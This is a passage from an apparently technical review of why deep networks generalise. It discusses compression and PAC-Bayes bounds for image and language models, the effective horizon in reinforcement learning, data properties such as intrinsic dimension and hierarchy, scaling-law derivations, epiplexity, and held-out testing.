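The first informative bounds for modern networks used this tolerance. In *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, Dziugaite and Roy (2017) started from a trained network and used gradient descent to search for a distribution Q over nearby weights that minimised the PAC-Bayes bound. The networks had up to millions of parameters and were trained on a two-class version of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits. The resulting bounds on the error rate were between 16% and 22%, while the error on held-out digits was about 3%. A bound based on VC dimension would have been vacuous even for a network with only 72 units in its first layer. But the guarantee applies to a randomised network that draws new weights from Q for every prediction, which people don't normally use.

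*Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale* (Zhou, Veitch and colleagues, 2018) gave the first informative bound for ImageNet. It used compression methods developed to run networks on mobile phones, which set most of the weights to zero and round the others to a few values. The bound combines the length of the compressed network's description with the network's tolerance to small weight changes. *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* (2022) achieved much shorter descriptions by training networks within a small subspace of their parameters.

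| Data | Random guessing | 2018: size, error bound | 2022: size, error bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, ten digits | 90% | 6.23 KB, 46% | 0.38 KB, 11.55% |
| ImageNet, 1,000 categories | 99.9% | 358 KB, 96.5% | 46.3 KB, 94.1% |

On the digits, the newer bound is close enough to be useful, although an ordinary small network gets only about 1% of them wrong. On ImageNet, both bounds are only minimally informative. An error bound of 94.1% means that at least 5.9% of the answers are right, about 59 times as many as by guessing. But uncompressed networks of the type used in 2022 mislabel roughly 20% to 30% of new ImageNet photographs.

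By the formula above, 46.3 KB gives a gap of about 33 percentage points, so the other 60 or so points of the ImageNet bound must come from mistakes the compressed network makes on its own training images. Stronger compression reduces the gap but increases the training error, so the best bound balances the two. The guarantee applies to the compressed network, and it transfers to the network people would use only if the two give nearly the same answers, which the bound does not ensure. In Nagarajan and Kolter's noise example, setting the noise weights to zero gives a classifier with very few parameters and a good bound, but no uniform convergence argument can extend that bound to the original classifier.

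Zhou and colleagues point out that such bounds are useful as evidence that some property of the network, here its compressibility, is relevant to its success, while held-out data are much better for measuring the error. They support this with a theorem that a model with a strong tendency to overfit cannot be compressed beyond a certain limit, and with experiments in which networks trained on partly random labels needed more bits. This is reasonable evidence that compressibility and generalisation are connected, but weaker evidence that compressibility accounts for all of the observed accuracy, since compression removes a large part of that accuracy.

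### Bounds for language models

Language models are usually trained to minimise the *log loss*. If a model gives probability p to the token (a word or part of a word) that comes next, its loss is −log₂ p bits. Uniform guessing from a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens has a loss of about 15.6 bits per token, and a good model's loss is far lower.

Neighbouring tokens depend on each other, so the first bounds for language models treated whole documents as the independent examples. Lotfi, Kuang and Amos (2024) point out in *Unlocking Tokens as Data Points for Generalization Bounds on Larger Language Models* that there are far fewer documents than tokens, that these bounds were vacuous for models with billions of parameters, and that they required compression so severe that the models wrote poor text. Lotfi and colleagues count tokens instead, using martingales, a mathematical tool for sequences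 in which each step may depend on all the earlier ones. With so many more examples, mild compression is enough, and they report informative bounds for models with up to 70 billion parameters (LLaMA2-70B). They describe these as the first such bounds for models that people deploy and that write good text, although the method still relies on compression, including rounding the weights after training.

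A martingale argument compares the loss on each token with the expected loss given the text before it. The resulting bound therefore applies most directly to other tokens that could have followed the same training passages. Bounding the model's loss on a new document requires a further assumption.

*Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (2025) considers how such bounds change as models grow. A training run is compute-optimal if it makes the best split of a fixed computing budget between model size and amount of text. The ratio of parameters to tokens then stays roughly constant, so K/m in the compression formula does too. For example, with 20 tokens per parameter and 4 bits per parameter, K/m is 0.2, and the gap for a loss between 0 and 1 would be about 0.26 at every scale. The paper's bound improves with scale because of two other quantities in it: in larger models,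 the loss varies less from token to token, and rounding the weights increases the loss less. This matches the general observation that larger models do better, but the prediction depends on two trends that the researchers measured rather than derived from the theory.

A 2026 preprint, *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, counts a model's active features instead of its parameters. With 200,000 calibration samples, the bound for GPT-2 Small is 14.84 bits per token, compared with a measured loss of 7.37 bits and 15.62 bits for guessing. For the larger Gemma-2B, the bound is 13.60 bits, compared with a measured loss of 6.43 bits and 17.97 bits for guessing. With only 32,000 samples, the GPT-2 bound rises to 20.11 bits, which is vacuous because it is worse than guessing, while the Gemma bound remains informative at 15.42 bits.

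The scale is logarithmic, so these differences are larger than they look. A loss of 14.84 bits corresponds to choosing at random from about 29,000 tokens, and 7.37 bits to choosing from about 165. A model that barely met the guarantee for GPT-2 could not write a sentence. The bound is informative by the usual definition, but it doesn't explain why the model is useful.

### A guarantee for accuracy after fine-tuning

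The closest match between a bound and a measured result for a large model is in *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026). Zhu, Alur and Kang studied fine-tuning in which a program checks each answer and rewards the model for correct ones. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, which has about 4 billion parameters, separately for mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries.

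With all 4 billion parameters to describe, the compression formula would again give a vacuous bound. Zhu and colleagues therefore treat the original model as part of the code, fixed in advance, and pay only for the change that fine-tuning makes. They proceed in three steps:

1. Fine-tune a "teacher" in the normal way, with no limit on description length.
2. Train a "student" to imitate the teacher, where the student may differ from the original model only through 3,984 adjustable numbers.
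3. Round each of these numbers to one of five values and compress the result.

The first step does not loosen the bound, because the formula does not depend on how training found the final model. For mathematics, the compressed change takes 7,726 bits, less than one kilobyte, and with 456,285 questions the formula gives a gap of about 7.7 percentage points. A language model also chooses its words partly at random, so Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers as an additional input, which makes the answer a fixed function of the question and these numbers. Estimating the student's accuracy from 4,096 questions, with 64 answers to each, adds a few more points.

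In all four subjects, the guaranteed accuracy was 6 to 11 percentage points below the student's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. The bound is for accuracy, which users care about, rather than log loss. It covers a compressed model, but that model keeps 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, so somebody might well deploy it.

The bound takes as given whatever the original model learned from its training text, so it does not explain why that model can do mathematics after less than a kilobyte of changes. The proof also requires the original model to be fixed independently of the examples. Several of the question collections had been public for some time when Qwen3.5 appeared in February 2026, so its training data may have included some of the questions. If it did, the assumption would be false, and the measured accuracy might overstate accuracy on new questions.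 Zhu and colleagues emphasise two other limits: the bound holds only for questions from the same distribution, and nobody has shown that much larger models can be compressed enough.

In one of the four tasks, database querying, the model can act before it answers by sending up to five exploratory requests and looking at the results. The same theorem covers this task because the database always gives the same response to the same request. The guarantee covers how well a finished policy will do, but not how much experience an agent needs to find a good one.

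### Agents that have to explore

Suppose a reinforcement learning agent chooses among A actions at each of T steps, and only one sequence of actions earns a reward. There are A^T sequences, and a failed attempt rules out only that sequence. Laidlaw, Russell and Dragan (2023) prove in *Bridging Reinforcement Learning Theory and Practice with the Effective Horizon* that this is essentially the worst case among environments without randomness. Some algorithm solves every such environment in about T · A^T / 2 steps, and every algorithm needs about that many in at least one of them.

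For the first 50 steps of the Atari game Freeway, with 3 actions available at each step, the worst-case bound is more than 10^25 training steps. PPO and DQN, two standard deep learning algorithms that explore mostly at random, both solve it in fewer than 1.5 million.

Other theorists had already proved bounds that depend on properties of the particular environment. Calculating such a bound requires a complete table of the environment's states and what each action does in them. Laidlaw and colleagues produced these tables for 155 environments, which they call BRIDGE: 67 Atari games, 55 levels from the computer-generated Procgen games and 33 small grid worlds. None of the environments has randomness, and most are shortened versions. They have 3 to 18 actions and last 10 to 200 steps, and some have tens of millions of states. PPO found an optimal policy within 5 million steps in 95 of the 155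 environments, and DQN did so in 117.

From the tables, one can calculate the average total reward of an agent that takes a given action and then acts at random. Unexpectedly, always choosing the action with the highest such average is optimal in 104 of the 155 environments. PPO succeeded in 80 of these 104, but in only 15 of the other 51.

### The effective horizon

Laidlaw and colleagues turned this pattern into an algorithm, GORP (Greedy Over Random Policy). From its current position, the agent does the following:

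1. It tries every sequence of k actions.
2. After each sequence, it continues at random until the end, repeats this r times and averages the total rewards.
3. It permanently adopts the first action of the best sequence and starts again from the next position.

There are T positions and A^k sequences, and each of the r attempts takes at most T steps, so GORP takes at most T² · A^k · r steps in total. This equals T² · A^H, where H = k + log_A r. The *effective horizon* is the smallest H for which GORP finds an optimal policy with probability at least 1/2, and it replaces T in the exponent of the worst-case bound. With 4 actions, 100 steps, k = 1 and r = 64, H is 4 and GORP needs about 2.6 million steps, compared with a worst case of about 10^62.

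H can be small even when rewards come late. If every correct action earns a point but the environment gives all the points at the end, random continuations still show which first action was better. If only one complete sequence earns anything, a random continuation almost never completes it, and H is about as large as T. For Freeway, H is at most 10.2, which gives a bound of about 180 million steps. That is over 100 times more than PPO and DQN needed, but much closer than 10^25.

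Laidlaw and colleagues compared the effective horizon with four other bounds. The table shows the rank correlation between each bound and the number of steps that PPO or DQN needed, for environments that the algorithm solved. A correlation of 1 means the bound ranks the environments in exactly the right order of difficulty. The last column shows the factor by which the bound typically missed the actual number of steps for PPO.

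| Bound | PPO | DQN | Typical factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst case | 0.24 | 0.15 | 72 billion |
| Time for random actions to try everything | 0.35 | 0.27 | 6.3 million |
| Systematic exploration of all states | 0.26 | 0.31 | 20 |
| Number of steps ahead whose rewards matter | 0.69 | 0.58 | 110,000 |
| Effective horizon | 0.81 | 0.74 | 31 |

The bound for systematic exploration is about the right size but hardly predicts which environments are harder, which is unsurprising because PPO and DQN do not explore systematically. Only the effective horizon does well on both size and ranking. It correlates with PPO's results about as strongly as DQN's results do, and their correlation is 0.77. It also predicts correctly in 86% of the environments whether PPO will succeed within 5 million steps. The worst-case bound is right in 63%, barely more than the 61% that always predicting success would get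 right.

The evidence is weaker for changes to an environment. *Reward shaping* adds intermediate rewards that make a task easier without changing the best policy. Across 77 shaped versions of the grid worlds, the correlation between the predicted and actual change was 0.48 for PPO and 0.35 for DQN. For DQN, the bound based on the number of steps ahead had a higher correlation of 0.70.

The theorem about T² · A^H applies to GORP. Laidlaw and colleagues also prove similar bounds for two variants that resemble PPO and DQN more closely, but the connection with PPO and DQN themselves is empirical, observed across 155 environments. Nobody can compute the table for the full-length versions of seven Atari games, so the team compared the algorithms directly on those. GORP did better than both PPO and DQN in two games and better than one of them in three others.

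A more basic limitation is that H is hard to calculate without the complete table, and anyone who has the table can also calculate the best policy directly. The effective horizon therefore explains after the fact why some environments were easy, but engineers cannot yet use it to predict how much experience an agent will need in an environment nobody has analysed. It also leaves out generalisation, the ability to reuse in one state what worked in a similar one.

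Without randomness, an agent can memorise one good sequence of actions. When the same actions can lead to different states, it needs a policy that responds to the state it reaches, and it usually has to generalise to states it hasn't seen. *The Effective Horizon Explains Deep RL Performance in Stochastic Environments* (2023) extends GORP to this case with an algorithm called SQIRL. SQIRL also explores at random, but it estimates the value of each action by regression on the states it has seen, instead of averaging over repeated visits to the same state. Its results resembled those of PPO and DQN about as closely as those two resembled each other, although it failed in some environments where one of them succeeded. SQIRL's success depends on how well the regression predicts values in new states, so a numerical guarantee for a neural network version would need an informative generalisation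 bound, which is hard to obtain for image and language models too.

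## What makes images and text learnable?

In the random-label experiment of section 5, networks classified new photographs well only when the training labels were real. Their success must therefore depend partly on how real labels relate to pictures. The no-free-lunch theorems show that learning needs some such regularity, but they do not identify it. Theorists have suggested that natural data may vary in only a few ways, that neighbouring parts of an input may be the most strongly related, that large patterns may consist of smaller ones, or that the data as a whole may have a short description.

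Researchers can measure some of these properties on the data alone and could use them to predict whether training will work. Other measurements need a trained network. These measurements may still predict how well a larger network will do, but they are weaker evidence about why the first one learned.

### Low intrinsic dimension

The *intrinsic dimension* of a data set is the number of variables needed to describe its members. If the river camera photographed a single fish that varied only in position, angle and distance, a few numbers would determine each picture, however many pixels it had. The *manifold hypothesis* is the claim that natural images lie on or near a low-dimensional curved surface (a manifold) in the space of all possible pixel values.

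Dimension matters because a learner has to infer the answer for a new input from the examples near it. If m examples cover a d-dimensional cube evenly, the distance from a new input to the nearest example is roughly m^(−1/d). If the correct output also changes only gradually with the input, a learner that copies the nearest example's answer has an error that falls as m^(−1/d). A standard ImageNet picture has 224 × 224 × 3 = 150,528 pixel values, so the table compares 150,000 dimensions with 30.

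| | d = 30 | d = 150,000 |
|---|---|---|
| m^(−1/d) for 1.2 million examples | 0.63 | 0.9999 |
| Fall in error from ten times more data | 7.4% | 0.0015% |
| Extra data needed to halve the error | about a billion times | about 10^45,000 times |

*The Intrinsic Dimension of Images and Its Impact on Learning* (Pope, Zhu and colleagues, 2021) estimated d for common image collections from the distances between pictures. Doubling the radius around a point multiplies the number of neighbours by 2^d, which is 4 in a plane and about a billion in 30 dimensions. The estimator uses this relationship to find the d that best fits the distances from each picture to its k nearest neighbours. With k between 3 and 20, it gave 7 to 13 for the handwritten digits of MNIST, 13 to 26 for CIFAR-10 and 26 to 43 for ImageNet. The method requires no classifier, so d can be estimated before training.

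Pope and colleagues also tested whether intrinsic dimension affects learning. They used a generative network, which turns random numbers into pictures, to make images of two dog breeds from 16, 32, 64 or 128 random numbers. Classifiers needed more examples to tell the breeds apart when the images were made from more numbers, but enlarging the images from 16 to 256 pixels across made almost no difference. This agrees with theorems they cite, in which the number of examples needed to learn a well-behaved boundary between two categories grows exponentially with the intrinsic dimension and does not depend on the number of pixels. Classifiers also needed more examples on real image datasets with higher intrinsic dimension, with some exceptions at small sample sizes.

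The individual estimates are less trustworthy than the trend. When Pope and colleagues added noise to CIFAR-10 that guaranteed at least 256 dimensions, the estimator returned only 20 to 28, probably because there were too few pictures. ImageNet's true dimension could therefore be in the hundreds, even though its estimate is 43. Other estimators gave anything from 7 to 96 for the original CIFAR-10. If error falls as m^(−1/d), halving it takes 128 times as much data when d is 7 and about 10^29 times as much when d is 96. According to *On the Intrinsic Dimensionality of Image Representations* (2018), estimates disagree partly because they depend on how densely the data fill different regions, which is hard to estimate.

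Intrinsic dimension also does not depend on the labels. Randomizing the labels would make prediction impossible but leave the intrinsic dimension unchanged. CIFAR-100, which has 100 categories, got slightly lower estimates than CIFAR-10, yet the best accuracy Pope and colleagues list is 93.5% for CIFAR-100 and 99.4% for CIFAR-10. The theorems deal with labels by assuming a well-behaved boundary between categories, which nobody measured here.

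Even a reliable low estimate of the dimension would leave much unexplained. For handwritten digits, with 7 to 13 dimensions, the nearest-neighbour argument gives an error that falls as m^(−0.14) at best, while the measured error in section 5 fell roughly as m^(−0.43). Theorems allow faster rates when the correct rule is smoother than that argument requires, but then much of the explanation is smoothness rather than low dimension.

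### A bound for vision-language models

*How Much Data Is Enough?* (Thompson, December 2025) uses low dimension to derive a bound on the sample size for vision-language models. These models convert pictures and texts into lists of numbers, called embeddings, in a common space. To diagnose a scan, such a model compares the scan's embedding with the embedding of a written description of each disease. The bound covers every classifier one can get by rewording the descriptions without changing the rest of the model.

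Suppose there are N diseases, their descriptions vary in only d directions, and a small change in a description changes the measured loss by at most L times as much. Then

n ≥ c · [N · d · ln(L/ε) + ln(1/δ)] / ε²

examples are enough, with probability at least 1 − δ, for performance on the sample to lie within ε of true performance for every set of descriptions at once. The proof covers the space of descriptions with small balls, applies a counting argument like that of section 1 to their centres, and uses L to extend the result to everything in between.

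For ten diseases, d = 20, L = 10 and ε = 0.05, the formula gives about 430,000 times c. If the descriptions varied in all 512 directions instead of 20, it would give about 11 million times c, roughly 25 times as much. Thompson concludes that uniform guarantees are possible with the 100,000 to 200,000 annotated pictures typical of medical research, but specifies neither c nor d, so we cannot confirm this with the formula.

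Thompson's paper describes its central assumption, low dimension, as empirically supported because a few directions account for most of the variation in text embeddings, but it reports no measurement or experiment of its own. The formal derivation also mistakenly lets the descriptions range over the whole high-dimensional sphere, which would take far more balls than stated, so the result holds only if every description stays within the d-dimensional set. The bound takes the embeddings as given, so it does not explain how the model learned to compute them.

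### Locality

A convolutional network has two assumptions about images built into it. It combines neighbouring pixels first (*locality*), and it applies the same small filter at every position (*weight sharing*). A fully connected network has neither assumption built in, but it can represent any function a convolutional network can. If the fully connected network needs more examples, the reason must be how training selects among the functions it can represent.

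Zhiyuan Li, Yi Zhang and Sanjeev Arora proved in *Why Are Convolutional Nets More Sample-Efficient than Fully-Connected Nets?* (2021) that a convolutional network can need far fewer examples than a fully connected one. In their task, each input consists of d random numbers, and the label indicates whether the squares of the first half have a larger sum than those of the second half. A suitable convolutional network needs a fixed number of examples however large d is, while a fully connected network trained in the usual way needs on the order of d².

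The proof uses a symmetry of fully connected networks trained from random Gaussian weights: rotating all the inputs in the same way rotates the learned predictor but does not otherwise change it. Training therefore works equally well on the original task and any rotated version of it, so the correct version has to be identified from the data. A rotation in d dimensions has d(d − 1)/2 free angles, which is about 4.7 million for the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture.

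Zihao Wang and Lei Wu (2023) separated the effects of locality and weight sharing on a simple regression task. Ignoring logarithmic factors, fully connected networks need about d² examples, and local networks without weight sharing need about d. Networks with both properties need only about log² d.

Locality can also reduce computing time. Eran Malach and Shai Shalev-Shwartz (2021) studied labels that depend on a few consecutive bits at an unknown position. Ten consecutive bits out of 1,000 can be in 991 places, but if the bits need not be consecutive, there are about 2.6 × 10^23 possible sets of ten. Gradient descent on a convolutional network learns such local rules efficiently. For a fully connected network, ten neighbouring bits are no different from any other ten, so the task is as hard as finding the hidden subset in the parity problems of section 3.

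All these proofs use simple random inputs. They show how much a learner gains from locality when the task is local, but they don't show that photographs or recordings are local in the required sense. In *What Makes Data Suitable for a Locally Connected Neural Network?* (2023), Yotam Alexander, Nadav Cohen and co-authors proposed measuring this with *entanglement*, a concept from quantum physics that describes how strongly two parts of a system depend on each other.

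The entanglement calculation divides the features into two groups, such as the first and second halves of a sound recording. It multiplies the label by every combination of features, averages each product over the data, and arranges the averages in a matrix with one group along the rows and the other along the columns. The entanglement is the entropy of the matrix's squared singular values after they are scaled to add up to 1. It is zero if one row pattern and one column pattern account for the whole matrix. With 64 equally strong pairs of patterns, it is ln 64, about 4.2, and a local network then needs at least 64 channels between the two groups to represent the matrix exactly.

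Alexander and co-authors proved that a certain local network can predict accurately if and only if the entanglement is low when one divides the features into halves, quarters and so on. As they swapped the positions of more and more features in recordings of spoken words, entanglement rose and the accuracy of several common local networks fell. They also rearranged features to lower the entanglement, which improved accuracy.

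Of the properties in this section, this one is the closest to a test that uses the labels and can be run before training. But the equivalence is exact only for an idealised network that multiplies its features together. For ordinary networks, the evidence is a correlation. The theorem is also about what the network can represent, so it does not guarantee that gradient descent will find the solution. And locality cannot be essential for images, because vision transformers have much less of it built in and still match or beat convolutional networks after training on hundreds of millions of images.

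### Hierarchy

Whether a photograph shows a seabass depends on fins, eyes and scales that may be far apart. A network can handle this if small patterns form larger ones in several stages. To study this, Francesco Cagnetta, Matthieu Wyart and co-authors introduced the *random hierarchy model*, an artificial source of data whose hierarchy of patterns is known exactly, in *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2024).

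The model begins with a category and replaces it with a string of s symbols. It then replaces each of these with s new symbols, and so on for L levels. Each time, it chooses among m alternatives, which are fixed at random beforehand. These alternatives are like synonyms, because exchanging one for another never changes the category. The learner sees only the final string of s^L symbols and must identify the category.

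Take 8 categories, s = 2, m = 4 and L = 4. Each string has 16 symbols and results from 15 replacements, so there are 8 × 4^15, or about 8.6 billion, possible strings. The paper finds that a deep convolutional network needs roughly

(number of categories) · m^L

examples, which is 2,048 here. With a fifth level, the strings have 32 symbols and there are about 4 × 10^19 of them, but the network needs only about 8,200 examples. The number grows polynomially with the length of the input for deep networks and exponentially for shallow ones.

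Synonyms make this possible because they have the same statistical relationship with the category. Once the sample is large enough for these correlations to exceed the random noise, a network can group the synonyms and treat the problem as one with fewer levels. The formula comes from calculating when this happens, and experiments on trained networks support it. The formula is not a worst-case guarantee, because it relies on the rules being random. Random rules usually produce these correlations, but rules based on parity could hide them.

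The model shows that hierarchy can make a very large input space learnable, but its numbers do not predict how many photographs a network needs. Photographs have no specified values for s, m and L, and real objects do not fit a tree with the same number of branches everywhere.

*Compositional sparsity*, a property proposed by Tomaso Poggio, is more general. A function has this property if it is composed of a moderate number of simpler functions, each of which depends on only a few variables. In 2017, Poggio and co-authors compared how many units shallow and deep networks need to approximate such functions. For a minimally smooth function that combines 16 inputs in pairs, then combines the results in pairs, and so on, the bound for a shallow network is on the order of 10^16 units at an accuracy of 0.1. A deep network with matching connections needs on the order of 15 × 10² = 1,500 units for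 the same accuracy.

In *Compositional Sparsity of Learnable Functions* (2024), Poggio and Maia Fraser argue that every efficiently computable function is compositionally sparse. They see this generality as a strength because it would explain why deep networks work in so many fields. But it also means that compositional sparsity cannot distinguish learnable functions from unlearnable ones. The unlearnable pseudorandom functions of section 3 are compositionally sparse too, because a computer can calculate them with a modest number of two-input gates. The approximation theorem assumes that the network's connections already match the function's structure, but the learner cannot find that structure when the function is pseudorandom.

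Poggio's property may well be necessary for learning, but explaining why images are learnable requires a narrower property, such as a hierarchy whose intermediate stages are detectable in the data.

### Predicting learning curves for text

The loss of a language model tends to fall as a power of the amount of training text. *A Solvable Model of Neural Scaling Laws* (Maloney, 2022) analyses a simplified learner in which power laws in the statistics of the data lead to power laws in the loss. *Deriving Neural Scaling Laws from the statistics of natural language* (Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues, 2026) derives the exponent for real text from two measured quantities.

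The first quantity is the strength of the statistical connection between two tokens that are n positions apart, which falls roughly as n^(−β). The second is the uncertainty about the next token when the previous n are known. This falls towards a limit H∞, and the difference from the limit shrinks roughly as n^(−γ). The derivation has three steps:

1. In a sample of P tokens, random noise in the measured correlations is of order P^(−1/2). A connection over distance n is detectable only if n^(−β) is larger than this, so the model can use at most about n* = P^(1/(2β)) previous tokens.
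2. If the model makes nearly the best possible use of those tokens, its loss exceeds H∞ by about (n*)^(−γ).
3. Substituting the first result into the second gives an excess loss proportional to P^(−γ/(2β)).

Cagnetta and colleagues tested this by training transformers from scratch on TinyStories (short stories written by language models) and WikiText (Wikipedia articles). The table compares the predicted exponents with those observed in the learning curves. The predicted ranges are plus or minus one standard error, and the observed ranges are 95% intervals.

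| | TinyStories | WikiText |
|---|---|---|
| β, from correlations | 0.88 ± 0.06 | 0.94 ± 0.16 |
| γ, from uncertainty | 0.325 ± 0.003 | 0.265 ± 0.016 |
| Predicted exponent, γ/(2β) | 0.172 to 0.198 | 0.116 to 0.166 |
| Observed, first five points of the curve | 0.177 to 0.195 | 0.132 to 0.155 |
| Observed, all points used | 0.149 to 0.175 | 0.147 to 0.161 |

For TinyStories, the central prediction of 0.185 means that ten times more text reduces the excess loss by about 35% and lets the model use 3.7 times as many previous tokens. The theory agrees well with the learning curves, especially given that none of its constants were adjusted to fit them. On TinyStories, the agreement becomes marginal when all 12 points are included. Cagnetta and colleagues expect some deviation there, because the model's limited context eventually prevents it from using more distant tokens.

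Anyone can calculate β by counting pairs of tokens before training a model. There are far too many possible contexts of length n to calculate γ by counting, so Cagnetta and colleagues estimated it from the losses of trained models. Several architectures gave similar values, which supports the view that γ is a property of the text. Still, one of the prediction's two inputs comes from the same type of network whose behaviour the prediction is meant to explain. For WikiText, the central value of γ also depends on only three points.

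There are other reasons for caution. Rescaling the loss curves for different context lengths should make them coincide, but for a LLaMA-style model this worked best with β near 0.65, not the measured 0.88. The model's overall learning curve still matched an exponent of 0.185, although the formula would give 0.25 for β = 0.65. The experiments also reached a usable context of only a few tens of tokens, whereas commercial models train on trillions of tokens with contexts of over 100,000.

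The second step of the derivation depends on the learner. Cagnetta and colleagues expect the formula to fail for shallow networks, kernel methods and models that count word sequences, because these use nearby tokens too poorly. They also cite an artificial hierarchical task on which convolutional networks improve faster than the argument allows. The exponent therefore describes how a certain group of learners responds to the statistics of text, not a lower limit for all learners. The theory predicts only how fast the loss falls, not the loss itself. Power-law learning curves may not require power laws in the data, since Cagnetta and colleagues cite experiments by Barkeshli and co-authors (2026) in which such curves appeared on data without an explicit power law.

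### Short descriptions

Low dimension, locality and hierarchy each allow data to be described more briefly than arbitrary data of the same size. The most general form of this idea uses Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that outputs an object. There are fewer than 2^(n−k) programs shorter than n − k bits, so less than one in 2^k of all n-bit strings can be shortened by more than k bits. Almost every possible data set is therefore incompressible, which also shows why uniform averages over all problems are so pessimistic.

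Given the pictures, real labels can be described in far fewer bits than random ones. The 60,000 training labels of MNIST take about 199,000 bits to write down if the ten digits are equally common. The 0.38 KB network in section 5 takes about 3,000 bits, and its error bound of 11.55% implies that it gets at most that share of the training pictures wrong. A list of corrections needs at most about 53,000 bits, so someone who has the pictures can recover every label from fewer than 60,000 bits. For random labels, the probability of such a short description would be below 2^(−139,000).

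Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues investigated how general this is in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* (2023). Their convolutional networks compressed the labels of many tabular data sets, even though neighbouring columns in a table need not be related, and the resulting guarantees were informative. So even a network designed for one field can exploit regularities in data from quite different ones.

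They also generated number sequences from formulas of varying length and found that GPT-3 assigned higher probabilities to sequences from simpler formulas. Untrained language models with random weights also tended to produce simple sequences. This suggests that part of the bias toward simplicity comes from the architecture, though a tendency to produce repetitive sequences is very different from a bias toward the regularities of language.

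Compressing data shows that it has a short description, but failing to compress it does not rule one out, because no algorithm can calculate Kolmogorov complexity in general. Compression also works only after somebody has found a good model. The compressed networks in these experiments came from training, so the short description of the labels results partly from the success that it is supposed to explain. Goldblum and colleagues' results on untrained models avoid this problem, but they concern the learner rather than the data.

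The compression bound of section 5 applies directly to short descriptions, but it doesn't account for the computation needed to find them. Pseudorandom functions, for example, have descriptions not much longer than their keys, yet no efficient algorithm can learn them.

### Epiplexity

Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, include the limit on computation in the definition. Consider all programs that assign probabilities to possible data sets within a time limit T. For data X, choose the program P that minimises

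(length of P in bits) + (expected number of bits needed to encode X using P's probabilities).

At the minimum, the first term is the data's *epiplexity*, the amount of structure that a learner with limited computation can use. The second is its *time-bounded entropy*, the amount of information that learner cannot predict. For coin flips, the best program is very short, and nearly all the information is in the second term. A sequence that repeats 01 endlessly is low in both.

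Finzi and colleagues prove that, for any polynomial-time observer, the output of a pseudorandom generator has almost maximal entropy and almost no epiplexity. These measures therefore correctly treat the output as random to such an observer, whereas its Kolmogorov complexity is low because a short program can generate it. They also prove that, if one-way functions exist, some sources have epiplexity that grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the data size. This guarantee is modest, since estimates of epiplexity for natural data grow as a power of the data size.

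Nobody can search through all programs, so the researchers train neural networks instead. The simplest estimate is the sum, over all training tokens, of the loss at that point in training minus the final loss. This sum is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, and it approximates how much information the network has absorbed. A more rigorous method, in which a "student" network learns from a "teacher", usually gives a value several times smaller, but the two methods mostly rank data sets in the same order.

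With the rigorous method and a budget of 6 × 10^18 arithmetic operations, web text had the highest epiplexity, followed by chess games and then CIFAR-5M, a large set of synthetic pictures in the style of CIFAR-10. The pictures contained the most information in total, but more than 99% of it was random, such as the exact values of individual pixels. Finzi and colleagues used published scaling laws to extend the comparison to a trillion tokens and 10^25 operations, and language again had the highest epiplexity and images the lowest. Converting images into a smaller vocabulary of visual patterns raised their epiplexity considerably, so the ranking depends partly on the encoding.

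The scaling law that Hoffmann and colleagues fitted to language models in 2022 gives an idea of the size. After D tokens, the part of the loss that more data could remove is about 411/D^0.28 natural units, where one unit is 1.44 bits. For a trillion tokens and unlimited computation, the area under the curve is about 10^11 bits, or 12 gigabytes, which is less than 4% of all the information in the text. Ten times more text would make the area only about five times larger, so the description would get longer but use fewer bits per token, which is the ratio that matters for a compression bound.

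In the scaling-law estimate, high epiplexity goes with a loss that falls slowly, because the network keeps absorbing structure for longer, so high epiplexity does not mean that data are easy to learn. The low figure for images is consistent with the success of image classifiers, because it is for predicting whole pictures, whereas a classifier only has to predict the label and can ignore most of the pixels. Finzi and colleagues define a separate, conditional epiplexity for predicting labels.

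Finzi and colleagues propose epiplexity mainly as a guide to choosing training data. Text has the highest epiplexity, and what models learn from it also transfers most widely to other tasks. In a chess experiment, presenting the final board before the moves gave higher epiplexity than the usual order, and the resulting model was clearly better at evaluating positions and about as good at solving puzzles. They emphasise that epiplexity measures how much structure a model absorbs, not whether that structure is relevant to a particular new task. Measuring it also requires at least one training run, or a scaling law fitted to earlier runs, so it cannot predict from the data alone whether learning will succeed.

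## Can one check that the assumptions of a guarantee hold?

Somebody who wants to use a particular network needs to know how often it will be wrong. Testing it on fresh labelled examples gives an estimate of this error rate, which the properties in section 6 do not. The test relies on very few assumptions, although even these can fail.

### Testing on held-out data

Suppose that a network h is finished before anyone draws n labelled pictures from the environment to test it. Each test picture is then like the toss of a biased coin, which comes up "wrong" with probability L(h), the true error. By Hoeffding's inequality, the probability that the observed error rate differs from L(h) by more than t in either direction is at most 2e^(−2nt²). Setting this equal to 0.05 gives

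t = √(ln 40 / (2n)).

For 10,000 test pictures, t is 0.0136. With 95% confidence, the true error therefore lies within 1.4 percentage points of the observed one.

The formula doesn't include the size of the network or any property of the pictures, so the interval is the same for a straight line and for a network with a billion parameters. *Beyond Statistical Learning* (György, Lattimore and colleagues, 2025) points out that the difference between observed and true loss is of order 1/√n for any model specified in advance, so an interval one tenth as wide takes 100 times as many pictures. As with cross-validation in section 2, comparing many networks on the same pictures widens the interval only slightly if all the networks were finished beforehand. A developer who adjusts a network after seeing its test result loses the guarantee, because the network now depends on the test pictures.

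One must still check that the labels are right and that the pictures are fresh i.i.d. draws from the environment where people will use the network. The interval is for the rate at which the network disagrees with the labels, even if the labels are wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, compares the 50,000 validation labels of ImageNet with a later relabelling by people and finds that 11.1% of them name nothing that the relabellers found in the picture. A classifier that named only objects actually present would therefore score at most about 89%, a shortfall much larger than the ±0.6 points of the Hoeffding interval for 50,000 pictures. More pictures with the same kind of labels would narrow the interval but not bring it closer to the true error rate. Of the 1,892 pictures that all 66 supervised classifiers in the study got "wrong", about 61% were mislabelled.

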